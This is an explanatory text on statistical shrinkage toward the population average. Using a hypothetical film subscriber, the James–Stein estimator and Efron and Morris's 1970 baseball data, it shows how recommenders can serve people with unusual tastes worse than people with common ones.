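# Shrinkage toward the average and the service that unusual people get from AI

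## Estimating what a person wants from little evidence

Recommender systems, personal assistants and other software that chooses on people's behalf must estimate what each person wants, usually from a small record of what that person has done. When the record is too small, designers add data about other people. This moves the person's estimate toward the average for everyone, which statisticians call shrinkage. Shrinkage lowers the overall error across users, but the remaining errors tend to be largest for people whose wants are far from the average.

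### A subscriber with two ratings

Suppose Ruth joins a film service and rates two films, both slow black-and-white dramas. She gives each five stars out of five. To fill her home page, the service has to estimate how often she would give five stars to other films of this kind.

Ruth has rated two films, both slow dramas, and given both top marks. A recommender that took those ratings at face value would fill her page with slow dramas. But two ratings are very little evidence. She may have picked the two most admired films in the genre. People also tend to rate films they chose to watch, and they choose films they expect to like.

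The service could instead ignore Ruth's ratings and offer what most subscribers like, which is a reasonable guess for a random subscriber but may be a poor one for her. Or it could use both, showing mostly popular films with a row of slow dramas, and give her ratings more weight as she rates more films.

Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, lay out the same options for predicting a baseball player's batting average for the rest of the season from his first 45 attempts. The player's own early average predicts badly and the average of all the players does surprisingly well, but both theory and intuition favour a mixture of the two. How much weight each average should get for each player remains an open question.

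### Prior, evidence and posterior

Ruth's interests (or tastes, for films and music) are what is actually good for her or what she wants. Her inferred interests are what the service's software computes about her from ratings, viewing times and searches. The two can differ even when the service has plenty of data, because a rating is only a sign of enjoyment. When it has only two ratings, they can differ greatly.

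Some invented numbers show how the combination works. Suppose that one subscriber in ten loves slow dramas and would give five stars to 60 per cent of them, while everyone else would give five stars to 20 per cent. Before Ruth rates anything, the best guess about her is the average over all subscribers, which is 24 per cent. That guess rests on a prior, which is what the system assumes about a person before it has evidence about them. This one is a population prior because it comes from how tastes vary among people in general. Ruth's two ratings are the evidence. The raw estimate uses only those ratings, so it is two out of two, or 100 per cent.

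The system combines the prior with the evidence to get the posterior. Of a thousand subscribers who each rate two slow dramas, 100 would love slow dramas. If the two ratings are treated as independent, 36 of those 100 would give both films five stars (60 per cent of 60 per cent), and so would 36 of the other 900 (20 per cent of 20 per cent). A subscriber with Ruth's record is therefore equally likely to belong to either group. The posterior chance that Ruth loves slow dramas is one half, up from one in ten, and the estimated share of slow dramas she would give five stars is 40 per cent.

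That figure is much closer to the prior's 24 per cent than to the raw 100. Two ratings are too few to show whether it is 20 points too low, because Ruth does love slow dramas, or 20 points too high, because she is one of the other subscribers and happened on two films she liked.

*The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) describes a real case with the same structure. A physicist who was expecting twin boys asked Efron how likely they were to be identical. About a third of twins are identical, so the starting odds of identical to fraternal are one to two. Identical twins are always the same sex and fraternal twins are the same sex half the time, so a sonogram showing two boys is twice as likely if the twins are identical. This brings the odds to even. The answer combines the couple's own experience, the sonogram, with what Efron calls the experience of others, the one-third figure drawn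 from perhaps millions of earlier births.

How well this works depends on how closely the others resemble the person. In his *Rejoinder* (2010) to three commentators, Efron calls it a leap of faith to assume that the doctor's figure is both relevant and accurate, though an easy one in the twins case. For Ruth, the corresponding assumption is that the existing subscribers are a fair sample of people like her. If a service's first users were teenagers and it takes its prior from them, it will start with a poor guess about a seventy-year-old.

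### Cold start and collaborative filtering

A recommender faces a cold start when it has no data, or almost none, about a user. It has none about Ruth before her first rating. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) studies software agents that learn people's preferences from their choices, and defines a cold start as the point at which the agent has observed no choices. The agent's posterior is then the same as its prior. Without other information, such as age or the purpose of a trip, the system has no basis for treating one newcomer differently from another.

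*The Cold-start Problem* (2021), which grew out of work on television recommendations for a Slovak cable operator, begins with the problem that no clear point separates having almost no data about a user from having enough. In practice, designers give the person's own record more weight as it grows. *Modelling Users with Item Metadata for Explainable and Interactive Recommendation* (2022) describes a recommender that starts newcomers on the most popular items. Its measure of certainty about a user begins at 0.2 and rises by 0.2 with each item in the user's history, up to a maximum of 0.8 after three items. Ruth, with two films, would be at 0.6. The paper offers this as a simple heuristic, and there is no statistical reason for those particular numbers.

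Commercial services follow the same broad pattern. Netflix says that new members can choose a few titles they like, and that those who skip this step get a varied set of popular titles. What members watch later supersedes their first picks, and recent viewing outweighs older viewing.

Recommending what is popular is the crudest way to use other people's data. Collaborative filtering is more selective. It predicts what one user will like from the recorded behaviour of others, and many versions give most weight to users who have behaved similarly. For Ruth, the software would look for subscribers who also gave five stars to her two dramas and recommend what else they rated highly. Netflix lists members with similar tastes among the inputs to its recommendations.

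Collaborative filtering has to work from very incomplete data. Netflix once ran a public contest to improve predictions of ratings, and *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) notes that the contest's table of users against films was almost 99 per cent empty. Two subscribers can share a taste without having rated any of the same films. The simplest prediction is each film's average rating, the same for every user, and a collaborative filter is useful to the extent that it improves on that. With only two ratings from Ruth, it can do little better. It matches her with everyone who loved the same two films, but in the invented numbers half of those subscribers have no special liking for slow dramas, so combining their ratings moves the predictions for her back toward what most people watch.

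A population prior normally requires records of how other people have chosen in the same kind of task, which a new product lacks. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore take the prior from a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text. In one of their tasks, they give the model a short profile of a Swiss traveller and ask how much that traveller would pay to save an hour. They convert the answer into a prior, then correct it using the traveller's actual choices. The estimate still starts from general knowledge about people.

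### Why no starting point is neutral

The home page has to show Ruth something before she has supplied more evidence, and any selection will suit some newcomers better than others. Even an empty page with a search box favors people who already know what they want, so assuming nothing about her isn't necessarily fairer.

An old proposal, the principle of indifference, gives every possibility an equal chance, so its results depend on how one counts the possibilities. Suppose a catalogue holds 400 comedies and 40 documentaries. If every title is equally likely to be Ruth's favourite, her favourite is ten times as likely to be a comedy as a documentary. If every genre is equally likely, the two have the same chance. Both rules seem neutral, but they would give Ruth different home pages.

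Statisticians who disagree about much else agree that no "objective" prior represents ignorance. *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (2014) quotes José Bernardo and Adrian Smith saying so. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) cites remarks to the same effect by Bernardo, who helped develop these default priors, and by Dennis Lindley, who held that priors express personal belief. Default priors can still be useful, and the lectures also cite James Berger's defence of them as the method most likely to give a sensible answer for the effort involved.

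A default meant to assume nothing about a person can do worse than random guessing. Arcanjo and colleagues tested a prior centred on zero, which treats a user as equally likely to welcome or to dislike a longer journey or a higher fare. On two sets of travel choices, it predicted the traveller's actual choice 25.8 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent by chance, and 21.6 per cent, against 25 per cent by chance. Such a prior averages over imaginary travellers with strong tastes in both directions. Half of them want the fastest option, half want the slowest, and few want anything in the middle, so the predictions favour options with extreme features. These predictions are often wrong because real travellers mostly dislike both delay and expense.

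Recommending popular films worked well for new users in *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026). The paper attributes this partly to people's tastes, since the films they go on to like tend to be moderately popular. It also credits the stability of a signal pooled over many users, whereas methods that rely on a sparse personal profile amplify its noise. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) adds that a few familiar titles can help a new user trust the rest of the list.

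Asking Ruth some questions first would help, but the service must decide what to ask about. According to the survey, the usual approach is to ask for ratings of popular films, because a newcomer will probably have seen them. But most people like those films, so a good rating from Ruth barely distinguishes her from anyone else. Her rating of an obscure drama would reveal more, but she probably has not seen it.

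### Atypical people and data-poor people

A person is atypical if their true interests lie far from the population average, and data-poor if the service has little evidence about them. A person can be either one without being the other. Ruth is data-poor on the day she joins, but her two ratings don't show whether she is also atypical.

The two conditions are easy to confuse, partly because they can occur together. Someone whose tastes the service keeps getting wrong may use it less, and so continue to give it little data. But the two conditions are likely to lead to different mistakes.

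| | Little evidence about the user | Plenty of evidence about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Common interests | The popular default is mostly right. An odd early rating may pass for a real taste if the system leans on it too heavily. | Few errors, mainly in the respects where this user departs from the majority. |
| Uncommon interests | The system serves the user as if they were typical, and cannot tell them from an ordinary newcomer. | The user's own record can outweigh the prior, but few similar users exist from whom to predict films that this user has not yet seen. |

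Ruth will eventually provide enough ratings, but her tastes will still be uncommon, so a collaborative filter may continue to find few people like her. Extra data changes the service little for a newcomer with ordinary tastes, because the default was already close to what they like. Whether someone is unusual also depends on the domain. Ruth may have rare taste in films but listen to the same music as everybody else.

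In Efron's version of the baseball example, all 18 players had batted exactly 45 times, so the amount of evidence was the same for each. Combining each player's record with the group's cut the total squared error of prediction to less than a third, but it underestimated Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter who went on to average 0.346 against a prediction of 0.294. Forty-five attempts are only about a tenth of a season, so the example shows what happens to an atypical person when there is equally little evidence about everyone. It does not show that shrinkage would be as strong for someone with a long record.

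We can use statistics to work out how strong the pull toward the average is and how quickly it weakens as a subscriber's record grows. But we have to measure who gets worse service and by how much, since a rule that helps most subscribers could leave someone like Ruth slightly worse off or hardly served at all. Ruth might respond by searching for slow dramas by hand or canceling her subscription, or she might watch what the page offers and come to like it. If she came to like it, the service's predictions about her would grow more accurate, and any complaint she had would be harder to state. Perhaps she merely had worse service for a while, or perhaps the pressure to become more like the other subscribers harmed her in itself, even if she ended up content.

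## How shrinkage pulls the estimate of one person toward the average

How far shrinkage moves Ruth's estimate depends on how noisy her ratings are and how much subscribers' true tastes differ. The earlier calculation had only two kinds of subscriber, those who love slow dramas and everyone else. If tastes vary by degree instead, a short formula gives the size of the pull and the resulting expected error for a typical or an atypical person.

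### One number for each person

Suppose the service estimates θ (theta), a number measuring how much each subscriber truly likes slow dramas. The population prior, which describes how θ varies across all subscribers, is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance T. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so T is large when people's tastes differ a lot.

The service has only the person's ratings. Each rating equals θ plus a random error with mean zero and variance s. The error covers everything that isn't stable taste, such as a bad evening or an unusually good film. The raw estimate of θ is x, the average of n ratings. If the errors are independent, x has an error variance of v = s/n, so four times as many ratings cut it to a quarter.

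Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible θ by the probability of the data if that θ were the true one. When both curves are normal, the product is proportional to e raised to the power of minus one half of

(θ − m)²/T + (x − θ)²/v

The left-hand term grows as θ moves away from the population mean, and the right-hand term grows as θ moves away from the person's own average. The sum is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is another bell curve, and its mean lies where the sum is smallest. At that point (θ − m)/T = (x − θ)/v. Solving for θ gives

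posterior mean = (1 − B)x + Bm, where B = v/(v + T)

B is the fraction of the distance from x to m that the estimate moves. It is close to 1 when the data are mostly noise, and close to 0 when the person's record is long or people differ widely. (Efron uses the letter B for the weight on the person's own average, which is 1 − B here.)

Suppose T = 1 and s = 4. The error in one rating then has a standard deviation of 2, twice the standard deviation of people's tastes. B is 0.8 after one rating, 0.5 after four and 0.2 after sixteen. After that the pull weakens more and more slowly, and B reaches 0.1 only after 36 ratings and 0.05 after 76.

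As Pericchi and Pérez point out, a normal prior moves everyone by the same fraction of their distance from the mean. This fraction, B, doesn't depend on x, so the people with the most unusual records move farthest. A larger T would weaken the pull on everybody, not only on these people. The fraction is constant because the prior is a bell curve, which makes extreme tastes very rare. Under priors that make exceptional people less rare, the pull levels off or fades at the extremes.

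### The error for a typical and an atypical person

Take one person whose true value lies at distance d from the mean, so that θ = m + d. Their average is x = m + d + e, where e is the random error. Putting this into the formula for the posterior mean gives

estimate = m + (1 − B)d + (1 − B)e

Over all the sets of ratings this person might have given, e averages zero. The estimate therefore averages m + (1 − B)d, which is closer to the mean than the truth by Bd. This is the bias. The random part, (1 − B)e, has variance (1 − B)²v. Expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

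expected squared error = (1 − B)²v + B²d²

A stronger pull reduces the noise and increases the bias. For someone at the population mean, d is zero and there is no bias, so the pull can only reduce the error. For everyone else, the bias term grows with the square of their distance from the mean. The raw estimate has no pull, so its expected squared error is v for everyone, however unusual they are.

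The table shows this calculation for a typical person (d = 0) and for a person two standard deviations from the mean (d = 2). About one person in twenty is at least that far from the mean.

| Ratings | B | Raw estimate, anyone | Shrunken estimate, d = 0 | Shrunken estimate, d = 2 | Shrunken estimate, average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.16 | 2.72 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
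| 16 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.2 |

On average over everyone, shrinkage removes a fraction B of the raw error: 80 per cent after one rating, 50 per cent after four and 20 per cent after sixteen. No other way of combining the ratings with this prior has a lower average squared error, so a designer who wants to minimise that error has a strong reason to shrink.

After one rating, though, the atypical person's expected squared error is 2.72, which is 17 times the typical person's. Only 0.16 of that comes from noise. The other 2.56 comes from bias, which always pulls the estimate toward the mean. If this person's true value is 2 and the mean is 0, the estimate averages 0.4 after one rating, 1 after four and 1.6 after sixteen.

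The typical person gets accurate estimates because the service starts everyone at the mean, which is exactly right for that person. Their squared error rises at first, from 0.16 after one rating to 0.25 after four, because noise in their record begins to affect the estimate. It then falls as the record grows. The atypical person starts with a squared error of 4, which falls only as the service gets data about them.

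### Who would do better with the raw estimate

Shrinkage gives a person a lower expected error than the raw estimate when

(1 − B)²v + B²d² < v

Moving the noise term to the right leaves B²d² < v(2B − B²). Dividing by B² gives d² < 2v/B − v. Since v/B equals v + T, the condition is

d² < 2T + v

Shrinkage improves the estimate of a person if their squared distance from the mean is less than the error variance of their own record plus twice the variance of people's tastes. Noisier data raise this limit because they make the raw estimate worse.

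In the worked example, the line is 2.45 standard deviations from the mean after one rating, 1.73 after four and 1.5 after sixteen. On a bell curve, about 1.4 per cent of people are beyond it after one rating, 8 per cent after four and 13 per cent after sixteen. The share levels off at about 16 per cent as the record grows. These shares assume a bell curve, but the condition applies to a population of any shape. The people beyond the line must always be a minority, because the average of d² across everyone is T.

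So with the least data, shrinkage lowers the expected error for almost everyone, including most people with uncommon tastes. After one rating, switching it off would raise the expected error for the person at d = 2 from 2.72 to 4. But the gap in error between that person and a typical person is also widest at this point, and shrinkage creates that gap, since the raw estimate has the same expected error for both.

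After two ratings, the raw and shrunken estimates have the same expected error for the person at d = 2. From the third rating onward, the raw estimate is better for them. The shrunken estimate's expected error exceeds the raw estimate's by B²(d² − 2T − v), which for this person peaks at 0.25 after four ratings and falls to 0.07 after sixteen. As records grow, shrinkage makes the estimate worse for more people, but the added error eventually becomes very small because the two estimates converge. Whether the average gain in accuracy justifies the added error for these people is a moral question.

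### Two senses of "unbiased"

Statisticians call an estimate unbiased if it is right on average. The average can be over all the people who produced the same record, or over all the records one person might have produced. A shrunken estimate is unbiased in the first sense but, for almost everyone, biased in the second.

With four ratings and m = 0, the service estimates a true value of 1 for every subscriber whose ratings averaged 2. The true values of these subscribers follow the posterior, a bell curve with a mean of 1, so the estimate is right on average. The raw estimate of 2 would be too high for 92 per cent of them. A true value of 1 with an error of +1 gives the same average rating as a true value of 3 with an error of −1, and the two errors are equally likely. But people with true values near 1 outnumber those near 3 by about 55 to 1, so most of the subscribers who averaged 2 had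 positive errors.

If a subscriber whose true value is 2 rated many different sets of four slow dramas, her averages, which are the raw estimates, would scatter around 2 and so be right on average. The service's estimates would scatter around 1, and about 98 per cent of them would be too low.

| Four ratings, mean of 0 | True value, on average | Raw estimate, on average | Shrunken estimate, on average |
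|---|---|---|---|
| People whose ratings averaged 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| People whose true value is 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both rows are correct because they describe different groups of people. Most people who scored 2 have true values below 2, and many people whose true value is 2 got a different score.

Ruth's two five-star ratings give the same result. The earlier estimate of 40 per cent is exactly right on average for people with her record. But suppose Ruth does love slow dramas, and her true figure is 60 per cent. She had a 36 per cent chance of giving both films five stars, in which case the service would have estimated 40 per cent; a 48 per cent chance of giving five stars to just one, for an estimate of 26 per cent; and a 16 per cent chance of giving five stars to neither, for an estimate of 21 per cent. Weighted by their chances, these estimates average 30 per cent, half her true figure.

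A service has only a person's record to go on when it chooses what to show, so it has good reason to care about the average across people with the same record. Efron describes another advantage of shrinkage, using data from a prostate cancer study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in patients and healthy men. The highest score for any gene, 5.29, probably reflected luck as well as a real difference, and shrinkage reduced the estimate to 4.11. If the prior is right, this estimate needs no further correction for the fact that researchers picked out the gene because it had the highest score. In the same way, a service could pick out the subscribers with the most extreme records and still be right about them on average. Efron leaves open how far this holds when the prior is itself estimated from the data.

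None of this removes the bias for the subscriber whose true value is 2. Averaged over the records her tastes could produce, the service's estimates understate how unusual she is.

### Stein's result

So far we have assumed that the service knows m and T and that tastes follow a bell curve. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein showed that shrinkage can lower the total error without either assumption. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* describes the version he published with Willard James in 1961.

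Suppose there are N separate quantities to estimate, at least three of them, and their true values can be anything at all. Each comes with one observation, which has a normal error of variance 1. The raw estimates are the observations themselves, and their total expected squared error is N. James and Stein instead multiplied every observation by

1 − (N − 2)/S

where S is the sum of the squared observations. This moves each estimate toward zero. The total expected squared error is then lower than N for every possible set of true values. The same holds for shrinkage toward any other point fixed in advance, and with four or more quantities it holds for shrinkage toward the group's own average.

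The proof starts from an identity that holds for any estimates. Their total expected error equals the expected squared distance between the estimates and the observations, minus N, plus twice the sum of the covariances between each estimate and its own observation. When the errors are normal, integration by parts turns each covariance into the average rate at which the estimate changes as its own observation changes. For the James–Stein estimates, the squared distance is (N − 2)²/S and the rates of change add up to N − (N − 2)²/S. Putting these together gives

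total expected error = N − average of (N − 2)²/S

The amount subtracted is positive whenever N is at least three.

The result seemed paradoxical because the quantities can be unrelated. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* explains it in terms of spread. Random errors scatter the observations more widely than the true values, so the sum of the squared observations exceeds the sum of the squared true values by N on average. Shrinkage removes this excess. If the true values lie far from the point toward which the method shrinks, S is large, the multiplier is close to 1 and the estimates hardly move, so shrinkage brings little improvement but no net loss. The improvement is large when the true values cluster near that point.

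For a service with many users, having to estimate the population prior adds very little error. With ten quantities whose true values vary as much as their errors do, the James–Stein estimator's total squared error is 20 per cent higher than it would be if the prior were known. By the same formula, it would be 0.2 per cent higher with a thousand quantities.

Stein's result concerns the total error across all the quantities, and shrinkage can make the estimate of an individual quantity much worse. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a thousand simulations with ten quantities, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4. Shrinkage reduced the average squared error for each of the nine from about 1 to between 0.58 and 0.88, but raised it from 1.08 to 2.04 for the one at 4. The total still fell from 10.12 to 8.13.

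*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) shows that when N quantities are estimated together, shrinkage can at worst raise the expected error for one of them to about N/4 times what it would be without shrinkage. With 18 quantities, that is about 4.5 times. A larger group therefore makes a larger individual loss possible, even though shrinkage is still guaranteed to reduce the total expected error.

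### Eighteen baseball players

The baseball example described earlier comes from Efron and Morris, who tested the method on 18 major-league players in the 1970 season. A batting average is the share of a player's official attempts, or at-bats, that end in a hit. Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente because they wanted at least one extreme player, and they expected him to count against the method. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

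The 18 players had a combined batting average of 0.265. From the spread of their records, Efron and Morris estimated B at 0.79, almost the same as its value after a single rating in the worked example. Over 45 at-bats, chance alone would give a player's average a standard deviation of about 0.066, roughly twice the spread of real ability implied by their estimate. On these figures, a player would need about 170 at-bats before his own record counted as much as the group's.

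Efron and Morris compared the methods on a scale where every player's error has about the same variance. On that scale, the raw estimates had a total squared error of 17.56 and the shrunken estimates had 5.01. Pericchi and Pérez give mean squared errors on the ordinary scale, and the square roots of those errors give the size of a typical miss.

| Prediction for the rest of the season | Typical miss |
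|---|---|
| The player's own average over 45 at-bats | 0.065 |
| The group's average, 0.265, for every player | 0.037 |
| Efron and Morris's mixture of the two | 0.035 |

Most of the improvement came from using the group's average at all.

The mixture was closer than the raw estimate to the rest-of-season average for 15 of the 18 players. The exceptions were Clemente and two weaker hitters, Ron Swoboda and Ellie Rodriguez, whose early averages happened to be nearly right. The rest-of-season averages are noisy measures of ability, and one is based on only 70 at-bats. Efron and Morris note that this noise adds the same amount to every method's error, which makes the advantage of shrinkage look smaller than it is.

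### Looking exceptional and being exceptional

Four players batted 0.333 or better over their first 45 at-bats.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Efron and Morris's prediction | Rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| Frank Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| Frank Howard | 0.356 | 0.281 | 0.276 |
| Jay Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.222 |

(Efron's prediction of 0.294 for Clemente comes from applying the method directly to the batting averages, without the change of scale.)

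These four players' early records averaged 0.367. The shrinkage predictions for them averaged 0.284, and they went on to average 0.286. With only four players, luck must account for some of the closeness, but the example shows how shrinkage can be right about people who look exceptional.

Clemente had 18 hits in his 45 early at-bats and Johnstone had 15. Afterward, Clemente had the highest average of all 18 players and Johnstone the third lowest. The shrinkage prediction was 0.056 too low for Clemente and 0.055 too high for Johnstone. A rule that gave more weight to striking early records would have raised both predictions, making Clemente's more accurate and Johnstone's less accurate. Johnstone's early average alone would have been 0.111 too high as a prediction.

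An exceptional player can also start poorly. Thurman Munson had only 8 hits in his first 45 at-bats, an average of 0.178, and then batted 0.316, the second-best figure in the group. The shrunken estimate for him was 0.244, which was the largest miss among the 18 players but still much closer than the raw estimate, because the average happened to lie in the right direction. Shrinkage therefore doesn't always make the estimate worse for an unusual person.

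In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron calls this difficulty the Clemente problem. A low total error can hide poor results for genuinely unusual cases, and Clemente's estimate relied too heavily on data from a group of less talented players. Koenker and Gu (2026) also warn, in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, that such methods may do well overall yet "fail spectacularly" for some individuals or subgroups. This concern is behind proposals to limit the pull toward the average.

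The 1970 figures are a milder case than the name suggests. Clemente's early average was 0.054 too high and the shrunken prediction was 0.056 too low, so the raw estimate would have been hardly any better for him. The formula d² < 2T + v predicts this near tie. With Efron and Morris's estimate of B, the point beyond which shrinkage is expected to hurt is about 0.081 above the group's average, at 0.346, which is where Clemente finished. Shrinkage cut the total squared error for the other 17 players by about three quarters but did not improve the estimate for him.

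More data would have made his position relatively worse for a time. With 90 at-bats the line moves in to about 0.332, which puts a true average of 0.346 beyond it. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* simulates this situation a thousand times, using a partly artificial version of the 1970 data. Every shrunken estimate for Clemente fell below 0.346, and the typical miss was 0.077, against 0.049 for the raw estimates. These errors imply a stronger pull than the chapter's own formula gives for 90 at-bats, so they probably exaggerate his loss. At the correct strength, a few of the shrunken estimates would be above 0.346, but their average would still be well below it.

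Efron and Morris knew from Clemente's performance in other years that he was an exceptional hitter. Anyone who followed baseball could have used those years to tell him apart from Johnstone, without guessing which of their two good starts would last. The film service has no earlier record of Ruth to use in this way.

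## From pulled estimates to the same service for different people

Ruth sees a page of films, not the service's estimate of how much she likes slow dramas. Whether shrinkage makes her page more like everyone else's depends on how the service turns its estimates into choices of films. That step can remove more of the difference between people than shrinkage does.

### What counts as homogenized service

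Service is homogenized when it differs less from person to person than people's interests do. We can test for this by comparing what people receive with what they would receive if their interests were known exactly. For a quantity, such as the share of slow dramas on a page, we compare the two variances. For a choice among a few options, we compare how often two random people get different options with how often different options would suit them best. If a page of slow dramas would suit one subscriber in ten and a page of popular films would suit the rest, two random subscribers need different pages 18 per cent of the time, but they never receive them if everyone gets popular films.

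The definition concerns variety, which doesn't guarantee a good fit. Suppose one subscriber in ten wants slow dramas and the rest want popular films. A service that gave slow dramas to the wrong tenth of subscribers would have the right amount of variety, but it would serve twice as many people badly as a service that gave everyone popular films.

Shrinkage makes estimates of people's interests vary less than the interests themselves. The service people get can vary even less, because different estimates often lead to the same choice. Both can happen without anyone's tastes changing, so they are separate from people's behaviour becoming more alike. The difference can be easy to miss in viewing records, because subscribers who are all shown the same films will mostly watch the same films, whatever their tastes.

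### How much the estimates vary

In the normal model, people's average ratings differ partly because their tastes differ and partly because of random error, so the raw estimates have a variance of T + v. Shrinkage multiplies each person's distance from the mean by 1 − B, which multiplies the variance by (1 − B)². Since T + v equals T/(1 − B), the result is

variance of the shrunken estimates = (1 − B)T

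The table uses the earlier values, T = 1 and s = 4. It also shows how many people have estimates more than 2 above the mean. With a true variance of 1, about 23 people in a thousand really are that far above the mean.

| Ratings per person | Variance of raw estimates | Variance of shrunken estimates | Raw estimates above 2, per 1,000 people | Shrunken estimates above 2, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
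| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 186 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 79 | 2 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 37 | 13 |

Raw estimates exaggerate the differences between people, while shrunken estimates understate them. *Empirical and Constrained Empirical Bayes Variance Estimation* (2019) describes the same contrast in survey statistics and adds that shrunken estimates understate differences more when samples are small. A service has less data on new users, so its estimates of their tastes vary less than its estimates for established users, even if new users' actual tastes vary just as much.

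The missing variance, BT, equals the average squared error of the shrunken estimates, which is the service's remaining uncertainty about each person. Suppose the service has four ratings from each subscriber and is deciding how many slow dramas to license. If it counts the subscribers whose estimates are above 2, it will find about a tenth of the true number. If it adds up each subscriber's chance of being above 2 instead, the total will be right on average. The service can therefore estimate well how many unusual people there are without knowing who they are.

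One could also stretch the estimates until they vary as much as people do. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026) discusses this problem for trials of a teaching programme at many schools. Researchers may want to estimate the effect at each school, rank the schools or describe the whole range of effects, and no single set of estimates is generally best for all three. Constrained Bayes, which Louis introduced in 1984, minimises squared error while requiring the estimates to have the right mean and spread.

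In the worked example, constrained Bayes multiplies each person's distance from the mean by the square root of 1 − B instead of by 1 − B. This raises the average squared error from 0.8 to 1.11 after one rating, from 0.5 to 0.59 after four, and from 0.2 to 0.21 after sixteen. After one rating, the stretched estimates do worse than giving everyone the population mean, which has an average squared error of 1. They would make people's pages more varied, but much of the added variety would be due to chance.

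### The evidence that uncommon people must supply

Now suppose the service must give each subscriber either the popular page or the slow-drama page. The slow-drama page is right for a share p of subscribers, who belong to an uncommon type, and the popular page is right for everyone else. Each observation, such as a film the subscriber finishes, points to the subscriber's true type two times in three.

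An observation that points to the uncommon type is twice as likely to come from an uncommon person as from a common one, so it doubles the odds that the person is uncommon. An observation that points the other way halves them. Let k be the net number of observations for the uncommon type, meaning those that point to it minus those that point to the common type. Then

odds that the person is uncommon = 2^k × p/(1 − p)

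If the two possible mistakes cost the same, the service does best by going with the more probable type. It gives someone the slow-drama page only when the odds exceed 1, which requires

k > log((1 − p)/p) / log 2

A third of an uncommon person's observations point the wrong way, so on average k rises by only one for every three observations. The last column of the table accounts for this.

| Share of uncommon people | Net observations needed | Average number of observations before an uncommon person first gets the right page |
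|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 30 |

A common person gets the right page with no observations, but an uncommon person must supply evidence first. The amount needed grows slowly with rarity, since a type that is ten times as rare needs only about three more net observations. It grows quickly as each observation gets weaker. If each observation favoured the true type by 1.1 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, someone whose type makes up a tenth of subscribers would need 24 net observations instead of 4. These figures assume that the service has a page for the uncommon type and knows how common the type is.

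Below the threshold, the evidence changes the estimate but not the page. With p at one in ten, someone with three net observations has a 47 per cent chance of being uncommon, up from 10 per cent, and still gets the popular page. A fourth net observation raises the chance to 64 per cent and changes the whole page. The next table shows the effect on a thousand subscribers, 100 of whom are uncommon.

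| Observations per person | Uncommon people who get the slow-drama page (of 100) | Common people who get it by mistake (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 |
| 8 | 47 | 18 |
| 12 | 63 | 17 |
| 24 | 86 | 9 |

At every stage, the estimated chance that a subscriber is uncommon averages 10 per cent across the thousand subscribers, which is correct. Yet after four observations, only 31 subscribers get the slow-drama page. A longer page doesn't necessarily help, because if the service fills twenty places by ranking films on the chance that the subscriber will like them, the same comparison can determine all twenty.

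The service could require the same evidence for both types, giving the slow-drama page to anyone with more observations for it than against it. After four observations, 59 of the 100 uncommon people would then get the right page instead of 20. But the number of common people who get the wrong page would rise from 11 to 100, and total mistakes would rise from 91 to 141.

Ruth is exactly at the threshold, because her two five-star ratings brought the odds that she loves slow dramas to even. If the two mistakes are equally bad, either page is an equally good choice for her. A third five-star rating would triple the odds, to a 75 per cent chance that she loves slow dramas.

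The mistakes may not cost the same. Let r be the cost of giving an uncommon person the common page, divided by the cost of the opposite mistake. The service should then choose the uncommon page when the odds exceed 1/r, so the condition becomes

k > log((1 − p)/(pr)) / log 2

Each doubling of r lowers the threshold by one. If r is 8, the net observations needed in the first table fall from 4, 7 and 10 to 1, 4 and 7. If r is greater than (1 − p)/p, the default changes and common people have to supply the evidence. A school kitchen that leaves nuts out of every meal follows this reasoning, because one mistake with an allergic child is far worse than many dull lunches. If uncommon films cost more to license and the company includes that expense when it weighs mistakes, r falls and the threshold rises. A designer who simply minimises the number of mistakes has chosen an r of 1, perhaps without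 noticing.

### Why a penalty pulls the ranking toward the average

Many recommenders use matrix factorization, a form of collaborative filtering that describes every user and every film with a short list of numbers, called a vector. Suppose each list has just one number. A slow drama might have the number 1 and a typical popular film −0.3, while a user's number measures how much they like slowness. The predicted rating is the film's average rating plus the product of the two numbers. With longer lists, the software multiplies the numbers in matching places and adds the products.

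The software chooses the numbers so that its predictions come close to the known ratings. With only two ratings from a user, it can fit them almost perfectly by choosing extreme numbers, which then predict other ratings badly. Designers therefore add a penalty for large numbers. For each user, the software minimises

sum of (rating − prediction)² + λ × (sum of the squares of the user's numbers)

and it usually penalises the films' numbers in the same way. The constant λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty.

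In 2007, Salakhutdinov and Mnih, in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, derived this penalty from a normal prior. Assume that each rating equals the prediction plus a normal error with variance s, and that users' numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance T. As in the one-number model, the most probable numbers for a user are then those that minimise

sum of (rating − prediction)²/s + (sum of the squares of the user's numbers)/T

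Multiplying everything by s gives the penalised sum with λ = s/T and doesn't change where the minimum lies. So a designer who adds the penalty to prevent overfitting has in effect assumed that people are probably close to average.

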